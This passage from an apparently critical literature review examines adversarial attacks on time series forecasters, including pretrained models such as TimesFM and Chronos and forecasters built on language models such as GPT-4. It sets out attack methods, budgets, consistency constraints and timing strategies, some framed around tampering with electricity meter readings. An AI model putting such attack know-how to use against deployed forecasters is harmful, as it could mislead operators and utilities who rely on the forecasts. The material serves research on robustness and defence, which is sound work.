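The attack pushes the forecast away from the model's own clean forecast, but Zhang and colleagues must have computed the scores from the true future values, which is also how they define forecasting accuracy. Their printed algorithm passes the clean forecast to the score instead. With that reference, the clean forecast would have zero error and no score could be negative, yet one of the reported scores is −0.01.

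The table gives the average RED across the eight datasets, with the lowest and highest.

| Model | PGD, average | PGD, range | SimBA, average | SimBA, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM | 33 | 14.6 to 48.8 | 2.2 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
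| TabPFN-TS | not tested | | 1.35 | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | not tested | | 0.43 | 0.05 to 1.11 |

Under PGD, TimesFM's average score is about a hundred times TimeMoE's. On electricity demand, TimesFM's clean error was 27% of average demand, so a RED of 27 implies an error of more than seven times average demand, which would be obvious to anyone looking at the forecast. Zhang and colleagues also mention that TimesFM's results under PGD varied a great deal, so a few extreme errors may account for much of the average; a median would show whether they do.

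The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. Chronos had its worst score, 1.11, on US births, where the attack raised its error from only 3% to about 6%. On the cloud computing data its score was only 0.20, but its error rose from 116% to about 139% of the average value. Pretrained models also learn from public data, and if a model has seen a benchmark series in training, its clean error will be too low and its RED too high.

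### Why TimeMoE's low score is suspicious

SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets. The scores were 0.41 for SimBA and 0.04 for PGD on the weather data, and 0.71 and 0.08 on the sales data. SimBA doesn't need the model's parameters, but an attacker who knows them can still run it, so a white-box attacker can do at least as much damage as SimBA did. PGD must therefore have missed harmful inputs, which is known as gradient masking.

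TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Suppose the router uses expert A for readings below 50 and expert B for readings above, and that B's forecasts are 20 units higher. At a reading of 49.9, the gradient measures only how A's forecast changes with the reading. If A's forecast rises slightly as the reading falls, PGD lowers the reading and misses the 20-unit jump at 50. SimBA finds the jump as soon as it tries a slightly higher reading.

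Zhang and colleagues similarly say that PGD fails because the router disrupts the flow of gradients. But they also suggest that this kind of sparse structure may improve robustness, even though TimeMoE came third from the bottom of the six models under SimBA. To find out how vulnerable TimeMoE really is, researchers could start PGD from the inputs that SimBA found, or keep the router's choices fixed while computing the gradient.

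The router may not be the cause. TimeMoE is also the only one of the four models tested with PGD that reads values one at a time instead of in patches, and it was trained with a different loss. The four models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of one component.

The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' explanation for why UniTS was the steadiest model under SimBA on every dataset. They credit its training on several tasks at once. Its clean forecasts were about as accurate as TimesFM's, so its steadiness doesn't come from ignoring its input. However, PGD raised its error on the sales data by 146%, more than it raised Moirai's or TimeMoE's. Retraining UniTS on forecasting alone would test whether the extra tasks help. The abstract of the December revision no longer mentions multi-task training or sparse structure.

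Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no PGD scores because, according to Zhang and colleagues, both turn each value into one of a fixed set of tokens, which leaves no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues overcame a similar problem in image defences, and their method might work here too. Until someone tries it, Chronos's moderate scores are only a lower limit on its vulnerability. For TimesFM, where both attacks work, PGD did 15 times as much damage as SimBA.

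### How small is small?

The budget has two parts. The attacker may change a fraction $r$ of the 128 readings, by default the most recent ones, and each by at most

$$\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{var}(x)$$

where $\operatorname{var}(x)$ is the variance of the input window. Each score in the table averages 16 budgets, with $r$ and $\varepsilon$ both set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Variance is an odd basis for the budget because its units are squared. If demand has a standard deviation of 2 MW, its variance is 4 MW², and the largest budget permits changes of 4 MW, or two standard deviations. In kW, the same series has a standard deviation of 2,000 and a variance of 4 million, so the budget permits changes of 2,000 standard deviations. The budget makes sense only if Zhang and colleagues first rescaled each series to a standard deviation of about 1. They probably did, since PGD used a step size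 of 0.05 on every dataset.

With that rescaling, the attacker can change each reading by between a quarter of a standard deviation and one standard deviation. In relative terms, these budgets are two to eight times the usual image budget, and even the smallest is two and a half times what Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed on time series classifiers. Some of the example plots use values of $\varepsilon$ up to 5. Zhang and colleagues call the perturbations minimal, which is hard to justify, because shifting every reading by one standard deviation could turn an ordinary day's electricity demand into that of a very busy day.

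A forecaster that repeats the last reading provides a baseline for these scores. Suppose its errors are normally distributed and average half a standard deviation in size before the attack. An attacker who moves the last reading by the full budget, without knowing the future, would raise its error by about half when averaged over these budgets, giving a RED of about 0.5. The PGD averages for TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai are 0.31, 0.47 and 0.92. On these assumptions, the three models are roughly as sensitive as the baseline, although TimeMoE's figure is too low because of masking.

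By contrast, if TimesFM's clean error was also half a standard deviation, PGD used changes averaging at most 0.63 to move its forecasts by about 17 standard deviations, or about 26 times the budget. Extending a straight line through the last two readings would be even more sensitive, with a worst-case shift averaging 50 times the budget over 48 steps, but that method is unsuitable for general use.

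Zhang and colleagues report no random-noise baseline. For TimesFM, the gap between PGD and SimBA still shows that the choice of perturbation matters greatly, but for the other models we can't tell how much of the damage random changes of the same size would have caused.

### Where the change falls, and how long the window is

Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient for every reading in the window and marked the 25 with the largest values. Most came shortly before the start of the forecast. A forecaster should rely most on recent readings, so this isn't a flaw in itself, but it makes the attack more practical. An attacker who needs to change only the last few readings can start shortly before the forecast, instead of almost a year ahead as in Dang-Nhu and colleagues' attack on share prices. Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions in the window, probably where its patches begin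 or end.

Longer windows made clean forecasts more accurate and attacks more harmful. With half the readings altered and $\varepsilon=0.5$, going from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. Part of this increase comes from altering 256 readings instead of 64. In a linear forecaster whose weights stayed the same size, four times as many altered readings would shift the forecast four times as far. If the weights shrank in the way Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe for classifiers, the shift would only double. The error grew by more than either amount, so the longer window seems to make the models more fragile for some other reason too. But if the sevenfold figure is an average over models, TimesFM may account for most of it. Altering the same 64 readings in both windows would show how much the length itself matters.

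Larger models were mostly more vulnerable to PGD. The exception was TimesFM, whose 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger version's poor accuracy on clean inputs, which makes any relative increase in error look smaller. They suggest that larger models are generally more vulnerable because extra capacity gives an attacker more directions to exploit, but the input has 128 dimensions regardless of model size. It seems more likely that larger models learn to respond more sharply to changes in the same inputs. Size made no consistent difference under SimBA, which doesn't use gradients, so the effect under PGD may partly reflect how useful the models' gradients are to an attacker.

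The attacks usually did less relative damage to long forecasts than to short ones. Long forecasts have larger errors even without an attack, which lowers the relative damage, and the tests at longer horizons also used a window of 256 readings instead of 128. Moirai was an exception and became much more vulnerable at long horizons.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that more accurate models tend to be more fragile. TimesFM fits that pattern, but UniTS and TabPFN-TS don't. UniTS was nearly as accurate as TimesFM and far more robust. TabPFN-TS had the largest error on unperturbed inputs on seven of the eight datasets, yet it was the second most vulnerable to SimBA.

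### Bending the forecast into a chosen shape

For the targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues built each target from the clean forecast $\hat x_\tau$ at step $\tau$:

$$y_\tau=a\,\hat x_\tau+c(\tau)$$

The forecast halves when $a=0.5$ and doubles when $a=2$. Setting $a=-1$ flips it, so a rise becomes a fall. On a series that isn't centred on zero, a flip would also turn a demand of 500 kW into −500 kW. A drift keeps $a=1$ and adds an amount that grows steadily with time, $c(\tau)=b\tau$. A local offset shifts only part of the forecast.

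Here RED measures how much of the distance from the clean forecast to the target the attack closes. A score of 1 means the attacked forecast matches the target, 0 means it is no closer than the clean forecast, and a negative score means it is further away. If the clean forecast is 100 kW throughout and the target is 50 kW, a score of 0.6 means the attacked forecast misses the target by 20 kW instead of 50. The table gives the average scores under SimBA with the smaller of the two drifts tested.

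| Model | Halve | Double | Flip | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| TimeMoE | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Moirai | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Chronos | −0.14 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| UniTS | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.14 | −0.10 |

So an attacker who can only query the model can move the forecasts of three of the six models about halfway to most of these targets. PGD did better on TimesFM (0.58 to 0.80) and Moirai (0.32 to 0.64). On TimeMoE, it again did worse than SimBA for every shape. For halving, it scored −0.13 and SimBA scored 0.60.

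The negative scores are better evidence about the attacks than about the models. An attacker who leaves the input alone scores 0, so a well-run attack should score at least 0. SimBA keeps only changes that bring the forecast closer to the target, though it could still score slightly below 0 if the search used squared error and the score used absolute error. But UniTS scored about −5 on local offsets to a quarter of the forecast, and that mismatch can't push the score below −1 if the offset is the same at every step. Something else must have gone wrong in those tests, so they are weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that local changes are harder to induce than global ones.

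The conclusion may still be right. If all recent readings are higher, a sensible model raises its whole forecast, so an attacker can raise the forecast by exploiting this correct response. No similarly simple change to the input would raise the forecast only between the 12th and 24th steps.

Beyond a certain point, larger budgets stopped helping the targeted attacks and sometimes left the forecast further from the target than smaller ones did. Zhang and colleagues call this oversteering. A larger budget still permits every smaller change, so this too is a failure of the attack's search.

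### Forecasters built on language models

Some forecasters reuse a large language model, a network trained to continue text. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied indirect attacks, tested three designs:

- LLMTime writes the series out as numbers and asks a language model to continue the sequence. They ran it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mistral.
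- Time-LLM translates the series into a form closer to text and passes it to a language model, here GPT-2. It trains on 10% of each dataset.
- TimeGPT learns from time series alone. The group counts it as a language model, but it is really a pretrained forecaster like TimesFM.

For comparison, they attacked two much smaller networks, iTransformer and TimesNet, which had been trained on each full dataset. Every model took 96 values as input and forecast 48. The attack budget was 2% of the dataset's mean, and the baseline was Gaussian noise of the same strength.

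Users can reach models such as GPT-4 and TimeGPT only by sending queries, so the attack estimates a direction from forecasts. The attacker adds a small random pattern $\theta$ to the input $X$ and measures how the forecast's distance $L$ from a target $Y$ changes:

$$g=\frac{L\big(Y,f(X+\theta)\big)-L\big(Y,f(X)\big)}{\theta}$$

The attacker then moves each reading by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of its entry in $g$. The target is pure noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the input, since a forecast that looks like noise is useless.

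This attack is very weak as printed. The numerator is a single number, so the signs in $g$ either all match those in $\theta$ or are all opposite, and the attacker only chooses between a random pattern and its negative. For a weighted sum of 96 readings, the worst pattern could shift the forecast up to about 10 times as far as a typical random one. Repeating the procedure would strengthen the attack, but the formulas don't include any repetition.

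Even so, the attack usually did more harm than noise did. The table shows the percentage increase in MAE, averaged over the five datasets, which cover electricity transformers (two sets), Istanbul traffic, weather and exchange rates.

| Forecaster | Random noise | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 7% | 33% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 11% | 30% |
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 6% | 26% |
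| TimeGPT | 3% | 25% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 8% | 13% |
| LLMTime with LLaMA 2 | 6% | 12% |
| iTransformer | 6% | 10% |
| TimesNet | 1% | 4% |

GPT-4 had the largest absolute increase, on the traffic data, where its MAE rose from 0.779 to 0.864 with noise and to 1.214 under attack. TimeGPT's average increase comes almost entirely from two datasets. Its error rose by 65% on weather and 51% on exchange rates, but by no more than about 5% on the other three. The 2% budget is large for exchange rates, because it is several times the typical daily move of a major currency pair.

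Liu and colleagues write that the attack did significantly more harm than noise across all models and datasets. But in 3 of the 40 comparisons of mean absolute error, noise did slightly more harm. Noise also lowered GPT-3.5's error on one of the transformer datasets, from 0.372 to 0.342. This drop is probably luck, and if luck alone can change the error by 8%, we can conclude little from many of the smaller differences.

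They conclude that forecasters built on language models are generally less robust than the smaller networks. The averages support this, although LLaMA 2 and Mistral were barely worse than iTransformer. I doubt that language is the reason, because TimeGPT was not trained on text and was about as fragile as GPT-3.5. The two small networks were trained on each dataset in full, while TimeGPT and LLMTime were not trained on it at all, and this difference could explain the gap. Training iTransformer on other datasets and testing it zero-shot would separate the two explanations.

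### Transfer, repair and newer models

Zhang and colleagues report in the abstract of their December revision that attacks transfer only weakly from one pretrained model to another. Attacks transferred much better in the experiments of Mode and Hoque and of Nehemya and colleagues, but those networks were all trained on the same data. The pretrained models differed in both training data and design. Weak transfer protects TimeGPT, whose parameters are private, more than it protects TimesFM, which an attacker can download and attack directly.

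The revision also reports that fine-tuning on adversarial inputs makes the models substantially more robust with little computation, even when those inputs come from a different field than the test data. Liu and colleagues had been pessimistic about adversarial training because retrofitting a model like TimeGPT could take months of computation. They recommended filtering the input or detecting anomalies in it, as the detect-and-repair system for electricity demand does. The two views may be compatible, since fine-tuning needs far less computation than pretraining. However, users of a private model have to rely on its owner to fine-tune it.

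Forecasting models have moved on since these tests, and evidence on newer ones is thin. In *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, a master's project, Achar (2026) attacked TimesFM 2.5, a later version of the most fragile model in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and then tried to repair it by editing its weights. Achar first traced the damage to a single layer. The repair borrows a method called rank-one model editing, which in its simplest form replaces the layer's weight matrix $W$ with

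$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Here $k$ is the signal that reaches the layer during the attack, and $v$ is the output the layer should give. The new matrix maps $k$ exactly to $v$ and gives the same output as the old matrix for any signal orthogonal to $k$.

On four electricity series, the edit reduced the mean squared error under PGD by a factor of 96 to 860, with little effect on other forecasts. It also repaired damage from FGSM and BIM, which Achar takes as a sign that the edit corrects a structural weakness. But the edit aims to recover the clean forecast, and a defender who has the clean readings can forecast from those. A new attack computed on the edited model would better test whether the weakness is gone.

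Black-box attacks are also improving. *TSFAdv*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attack that exploits forecasters' sensitivity to particular input frequencies. According to its summary, the attack needs far fewer queries than earlier methods and current defences don't stop it. Zhang and colleagues had already found that SimBA works better with wavelets, which are short bursts at a particular frequency, than with changes to single readings or with long, slow waves. If forecasters are especially vulnerable at certain frequencies, SimBA's scores probably understate what an attacker who can only query a model can do, even against the models that seemed most robust.

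## Attacks that must stay consistent as time passes

An image classifier usually reads a photograph once, but a forecaster runs again each time a new reading arrives, and its new input window repeats most of the previous one. If the window covers 96 hourly readings, each reading appears in 96 successive windows. Someone who tampers with a meter can give each hour only one false value. But most attacks on forecasters, including Mode and Hoque's, alter each window separately, as they would a new photograph. Su and colleagues point out that such attacks can assign the same hour a different false value in every window, which is impossible once a measurement has been recorded.

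### One reading with three false values

A simple forecaster, for example, takes three hourly readings at a time and extends the straight line through the last two, so its forecast is twice the newest reading minus the one before. For five readings of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 kW, its three forecasts are 53, 54 and 55 kW. An attacker who wants higher forecasts can change each reading by 1 kW. In any single three-reading window, the best change is to raise the newest reading and lower the one before it, which raises the forecast by 3 kW.

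| Reading | True value | In window 1 | In window 2 | In window 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | | |
| 2 | 51 | 50 | 51 | |
| 3 | 52 | 53 | 51 | 52 |
| 4 | 53 | | 54 | 52 |
| 5 | 54 | | | 55 |

The third reading would have to be 53, 51 and 52 kW at once. If each reading can have only one value, the attacker's best choice for the three forecasts together is to report 50, 50, 53, 54 and 55 kW. The forecasts then rise by 3, 1 and 1 kW, a total of 5 kW instead of 9.

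Over a long series the loss is larger. As a false reading moves through the window, each of the forecaster's weights applies to it in turn, so positive and negative weights cancel. For a forecast that is a weighted sum with weights $w_i$ adding up to 1, and a budget of $\varepsilon$ per reading,

$$\text{average shift}=\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\times(\text{average change to the readings})\le\varepsilon$$

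An attack that perturbs each window separately could raise the straight-line forecast for 24 steps ahead by $49\varepsilon$ every time, but a consistent attack can raise it by at most $\varepsilon$ on average.

Consistency may not weaken an attack whose only goal is large errors in either direction. For example, reporting 50, 50, 53, 52 and 55 kW shifts the three forecasts by +3, −3 and +3 kW. How much consistency weakens an attack therefore depends on the attacker's goal. It also depends on the forecaster, because a neural network's gradients change from window to window. A consistent attack might use those changes to exceed the limit for weighted sums.

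### How much damage remains

Su and colleagues attach each change to a moment in time instead of a position in a window. If $v_t$ is the reading at time $t$, and $\delta_{n,l}$ is the change to position $l$ in the window that starts at time $n$, they require

$$\delta_{n,l}=p_{n+l-1}\quad\text{and}\quad|p_t|\le\varepsilon\,|v_t|$$

Every window that contains time $t$ therefore contains the same change $p_t$. In the main tests $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the attacker can change each reading by up to 10% of its size. Their attack works on the whole test series at once:

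1. Cut the altered series into windows and compute the gradient of each window's forecast error.
2. For each reading, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
3. Combine the sum with a running total from earlier rounds, and move the reading by 1% in the direction that raises the error.
4. Undo anything beyond the 10% limit, and repeat for ten rounds.

In the five-reading example, the third reading has a weight of 2 in the first window, −1 in the second and 0 in the third. The sum of these weights is positive, so the attacker raises the reading.

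The tests covered four networks: FreTS, which uses simple fully connected layers; the recurrent SegRNN; the convolutional TimesNet; and iTransformer, a transformer. Each took 96 values as input and forecast the next 96. Averaged over the networks, the attack raised the mean squared error by 10.9% on transformer temperatures, 25.7% on electricity use and 9.5% on road traffic. These correspond to increases of only about 5%, 12% and 5% in root mean squared error. The largest increase in mean squared error was 55.6%, for iTransformer on electricity use.

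Eight older attacks did less damage under the same constraint, at most 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1% on the three datasets. But Su and colleagues used a crude method to make those attacks consistent: they attacked each window separately, then picked one of the resulting changes at random for each reading. Averaging the changes would have been a fairer test, because random picks break up sets of changes that only work together.

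They removed the constraint in one experiment, for TimesNet on the traffic data. The table shows the increase in mean squared error.

| Attack | Each window separately | One value per reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ATSG, an attack designed for forecasters | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| ADJM, which also chooses a direction | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Su and colleagues' attack | not tested | 15.5% |

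The best consistent attack did between a seventh and a quarter as much damage as these attacks on separate windows. The true gap may be wider, because the iterative attacks were poorly tuned. PGD starts from a random point, and ten steps of 1% are often too few to reach the edge of the budget from there. Even if the gradients always point the same way, the average change is only three-quarters of the budget. BIM scored exactly the same as FGSM, so its extra steps apparently added no damage.

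The extra damage from attacking each window separately also disappeared when the attacker didn't have the target model. FGSM inputs built for TimesNet without the consistency constraint changed the other three networks' errors by between −3.0% and +2.0%. Inputs built with the constraint transferred slightly better, changing errors by between −2.7% and +3.1%. Much of the gain from treating windows separately therefore seems specific to the network the attack was built for.

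Su and colleagues report no random-noise baseline, but an older attack that uses Bayesian optimisation, a method without gradients, may serve as a rough substitute. After the random picking, it changed a given network's error by almost the same amount whichever network it was built for, as random noise would. Its average effect was between −1.0% and +0.9%. The consistent attack is clearly better, unless the older attack used much smaller changes.

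Su and colleagues varied the window from 48 to 120 readings for SegRNN on electrical transformer temperatures, and found that longer windows weakened the attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that longer windows strengthened attacks on pretrained models, but they attacked each window separately. Under the consistency constraint, a longer window means that the same false reading has to distort more forecasts, which may explain the difference.

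### One change for many images

The closest equivalent for images is a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a classifier on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, look for a change $v$ within a budget $\xi$ that alters the label $\hat k(x)$ of at least a chosen share of images:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{P}\big(\hat k(x+v)\ne\hat k(x)\big)\ge1-\delta$$

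Here $\delta$ is the share of images that may keep their labels. The method goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ doesn't change an image's label, the method adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the result to fit within the budget.

Changes computed from 10,000 training images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 brightness steps, altered the labels of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. A change computed from only 500 images altered more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. A change built for VGG-19 altered at least 53% of labels on each of the five other networks tested.

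A universal change to images and a false reading in a time series must each work on many inputs. The universal change always alters the same pixels, but the false reading moves back one position in the forecaster's input at every step, and it has to be useful, or at least harmless, in every position. The universal change also has to work on images the attacker has never seen, while Su and colleagues compute their false readings for one series that they already have in full.

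A crude count suggests that universal perturbations of images and consistent attacks on time series are about equally constrained. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values to change, or about three for each of the 50,000 validation images. A consistent attack on one series has about one new value for each forecast. Yet universal perturbations still work on most images, while the attack on TimesNet lost most of its effect. This is probably partly because of how success is measured, since a weakened attack on a classifier can still change the label. Measuring how far a universal perturbation moves the classifier's scores would make the comparison fairer.

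*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) describes an attack on video classifiers that read a sliding window of frames. The attacker repeats a short clip of changes in a loop, but doesn't know where in the loop the classifier's window will begin. During training, the attacker therefore rotates the clip, moving frames from the start to the end, so that it works from any starting point.

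The same idea would work for forecasters. A repeating pattern gives each reading one value, and the attacker can prepare it without knowing the future. For the straight-line forecaster, alternating +1 and −1 kW works because it shifts the next-step forecast by 3 kW wherever the window begins. Nehemya and colleagues' fixed pattern of price changes would pass this test only if the victim's windows didn't overlap or the pattern worked from any starting point.

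### Acting before the future arrives

Besides having to keep false readings consistent, a real attacker is limited by not knowing the future. To choose one false reading, Su and colleagues add up gradients from windows that end up to 95 hours later, and they measure each forecast's error against the true values for the 96 hours after its window. An attacker using this method would need to know almost eight days of future values.

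Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, require the attacker to choose each change from past data alone:

$$r_t=g(x_1,\dots,x_{t-d-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the change at time $t$, $g$ is a network that generates the attack, and $d$ is the delay in computing and delivering it. As an attacker waits, they see more of the input but can change less of it.

Gong and colleagues tested a real-time attack on a network that recognises ten spoken commands in one-second recordings. The attacker plays five audible bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and has to decide when to play them while the person is speaking. The researchers first found good timings with a slow search that used the complete recordings, then trained a second network to predict those timings from the audio received so far. The real-time attack changed up to 43.5% of the labels, compared with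 90.5% for the best search with complete recordings.

The real-time attack's lack of access to later audio explains only part of that difference. The attack missed the search's timings by 0.114 seconds on average, but the network's predictions were still off by 0.109 seconds when it had the whole recording as input. Most of the error therefore came from the network imitating the search badly, and a better network might reduce the difference.

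An attacker who intercepts a meter's readings sees the newest reading before the forecaster does, which is a slight advantage over an attacker who talks over a speaker. But the attacker can no longer change earlier readings in the window, including the false ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the latest readings matter most, which suggests that the attacker still has considerable influence.

### Choosing when to attack

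Each act of tampering risks discovery, so an attacker may want to tamper only a few times. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of when to attack as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot. The attacker watches the first part of a stream of images without acting, notes which ones look easiest to fool, and then attacks later images that look at least as easy. An attacker limited to two attacks achieves on average at least 42.7% of the value that one with hindsight would get, provided the stream is long and in random order. Electricity demand isn't in random order, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, though an attacker may do better there because daily peaks are easy to predict.

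Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues apply a similar idea to forecasting. INTARG, their attack on a convolutional network, has access to the model but keeps only a limited buffer of recent data. It decides when to act as follows:

1. Two further models estimate a low and a high value for the next reading, which gives a prediction interval.
2. The attacker widens the interval by an amount computed from held-out data, so that it contains the true value as often as intended.
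3. The attacker compares the interval's width with the widths at recent steps.
4. If the width is among the largest 10%, the attacker alters the input with FGSM, BIM or a version of BIM with momentum. Otherwise the input stays clean.

The threshold adjusts as demand becomes more or less predictable. Many of the attacks on household data fell at times of peak demand.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that INTARG raised the error by up to 2.42 times compared with another attack, not with clean forecasts, while altering fewer than 10% of steps. The 2.42 figure comes from Pecan Street, a dataset of minute-by-minute electricity data from 25 homes in Austin, Texas. They describe the other attack as altering every step, but also say they matched the attack rates, so it probably altered a similar number of steps without selecting them by interval width. The table gives the RMSE under BIM.

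| Data | Budget | INTARG | Other attack | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.2 |
| Household | 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 1.4 |
| Household | 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.1 |
| Pecan Street | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 2.4 |
| Pecan Street | 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.140 | 1.9 |
| Pecan Street | 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 1.6 |

INTARG's lead over the other attack is largest at the smallest budget. On the household data, tripling the budget raised the error by only 0.030 under INTARG, compared with 0.158 under the other attack. Extending both trends back to a budget of zero gives an error of roughly 0.26 to 0.28 at the time steps INTARG selects and 0.05 to 0.09 for the other attack, so the forecasts at INTARG's steps were probably about three times as bad before the attack. These results are better evidence that INTARG selects steps where the forecast is already poor than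 that it selects steps where the forecast is vulnerable to attack.

INTARG may not be consistent either. If it alters the whole window at a chosen step and leaves the next window clean, the readings that both windows share change and then change back. It would avoid this by altering only the newest reading and keeping that false value in the buffer.

### Attacking the frequencies in a forecast

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, adapted an image attack that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2017, known as C&W. Instead of following the sign of the gradient, C&W lets a standard optimiser minimise the size of the change and the distance to the target together. For an input $x$, a change $r$ and a target forecast $y'$, Feng and colleagues minimise

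$$(1-\alpha)\Big(\|r\|_2+\text{MSE}\big(f(x+r),y'\big)\Big)+\alpha\Big(\big|\mathcal F(x+r)-\mathcal F(x)\big|+\big|\mathcal F(f(x+r))-\mathcal F(y')\big|\Big)$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies. The second half of the formula keeps the input's frequencies close to the original and brings the forecast's frequencies close to the target's. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the frequencies count.

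The attacks were tested on PatchTST, a transformer, and DLinear, a linear model, using six datasets and a budget of 0.25 on normalised data. The target forecast was the true future values raised by 10% of their magnitude. The table gives the mean absolute distance between forecast and target, averaged over the datasets, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Attack | PatchTST | DLinear |
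| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.313 | 0.308 |
| FGSM | 0.255 | 0.257 |
| PGD | 0.241 | 0.230 |
| C&W | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| Fre-CW | 0.200 | 0.202 |

Fre-CW gets 17% closer to the target than PGD on PatchTST and 12% closer on DLinear. Most of that gain comes from C&W, an image attack. The frequency term reduces the distance by only 0.001 to 0.016, depending on the model and dataset. Feng and colleagues also show an example in which the term makes the altered input look smoother, which may be its more useful effect.

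Even Fre-CW's small gain over PGD may come from tuning. For a linear model such as DLinear, the search for the change that brings the forecast closest to the target in mean squared error has no false optima, so PGD with suitable steps should find the best answer. Fre-CW still beat PGD on DLinear on all six datasets, including in mean squared error, which suggests that PGD stopped before reaching that answer.

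The target is also so close to the truth that the attack can improve the forecast. On one of the transformer temperature datasets, the clean forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.336, and Fre-CW brought the forecast to within 0.250 of the target. If the normalised values average 0.8 in size, the target is 0.08 from the truth, so the attacked forecast's error was at most about 0.33, slightly below the clean forecast's. A real attacker couldn't aim at this target, because it depends on the true future. Fre-CW also optimises each window separately.

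### What an attacker could do in real time

The TimesNet experiment is the only direct measurement of how much the consistency constraint weakens attacks. In it, attacking windows separately overstated the increase in mean squared error by a factor of about four to seven. I expect the overstatement to be large for other white-box results that average over overlapping windows, but one network and one dataset can't establish the factor. A stronger consistent attack would reduce it, and requiring the attacker to work without seeing future values would increase it, perhaps by a lot. No experiment has yet measured both constraints together on a forecaster.

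Earlier results overstate the danger much less for an attacker who wants to change only one forecast, such as the one an electricity supplier uses to buy power for the next day. That attacker can prepare the whole window in advance for that forecast alone. With the straight-line forecaster, they would lower one reading by 1 kW and raise the next by 1 kW, and the chosen forecast would rise by the full 3 kW. The forecast just before it would fall by 2 kW, which might reveal the attack. For a neural network, the attacker would also have to predict the genuine readings well enough to know which changes will work.

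Having to stay consistent over time weakens simple attacks little or not at all. Raising every reading by a percentage that never changes is consistent and requires no knowledge of the future. The fake orders that Goldblum and colleagues computed in advance are also consistent, because they are actual entries in the order book, which holds only one record of each moment.

An attacker who can rewrite the input every time the forecaster runs, for instance with malware on the same computer, doesn't have to keep the changes consistent over time. An operator can force consistency by saving each input window and checking that the readings it shares with the next window haven't changed. Some data providers revise old readings, so the check would raise a few false alarms, but it needs no machine learning and would expose most attacks that treat each window separately.

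## Attacks on AI weather forecasts

AI weather models are the forecasters whose input is most like an image classifier's. A classifier takes a photograph as three colour layers, and a weather model takes a stack of global maps, each showing one quantity, such as temperature or wind at a given height. FourCastNet, a model from 2022, takes 20 maps of 721 × 1,440 points, or about 20.8 million values. That is 138 times as many as in the ImageNet picture used in the linear account of adversarial images. If every value had the same weight, an attacker could shift the forecast about 4,600 times as far as random changes of the same size would, compared with 388 times for the picture. The real advantage must be much smaller, because tomorrow's weather in one place depends mostly on air that can reach it by then.

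Unlike a photograph, the atmosphere naturally magnifies small differences. A slight change in today's winds can alter where a storm goes next week, and a good model should reproduce that effect. So when a small change to the input causes a large change in the forecast, the network is not necessarily flawed.

### Forecasting by removing noise

GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, which means that it produces a forecast by gradually removing noise. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

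1. Take the current maps and the previous ones.
2. Fill a new set of maps with random noise. These will become the change in the weather over the next 12 hours.
3. Let a network estimate what the change would look like without the noise, given the maps from step 1, and use its estimate to remove some of the noise. Repeat this about 20 times.
4. Add the finished change to the current maps, and use the result as input for the next 12 hours.

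A five-day GenCast forecast takes ten rounds, or about 200 passes through the network. An ordinary gradient attack has to work backwards through all of them each time it adjusts the input. That takes a lot of memory and time, and the gradients also pass through random sampling, as in the attacks on DeepAR. If an attack fails for these reasons, its failure is weak evidence that GenCast is robust.

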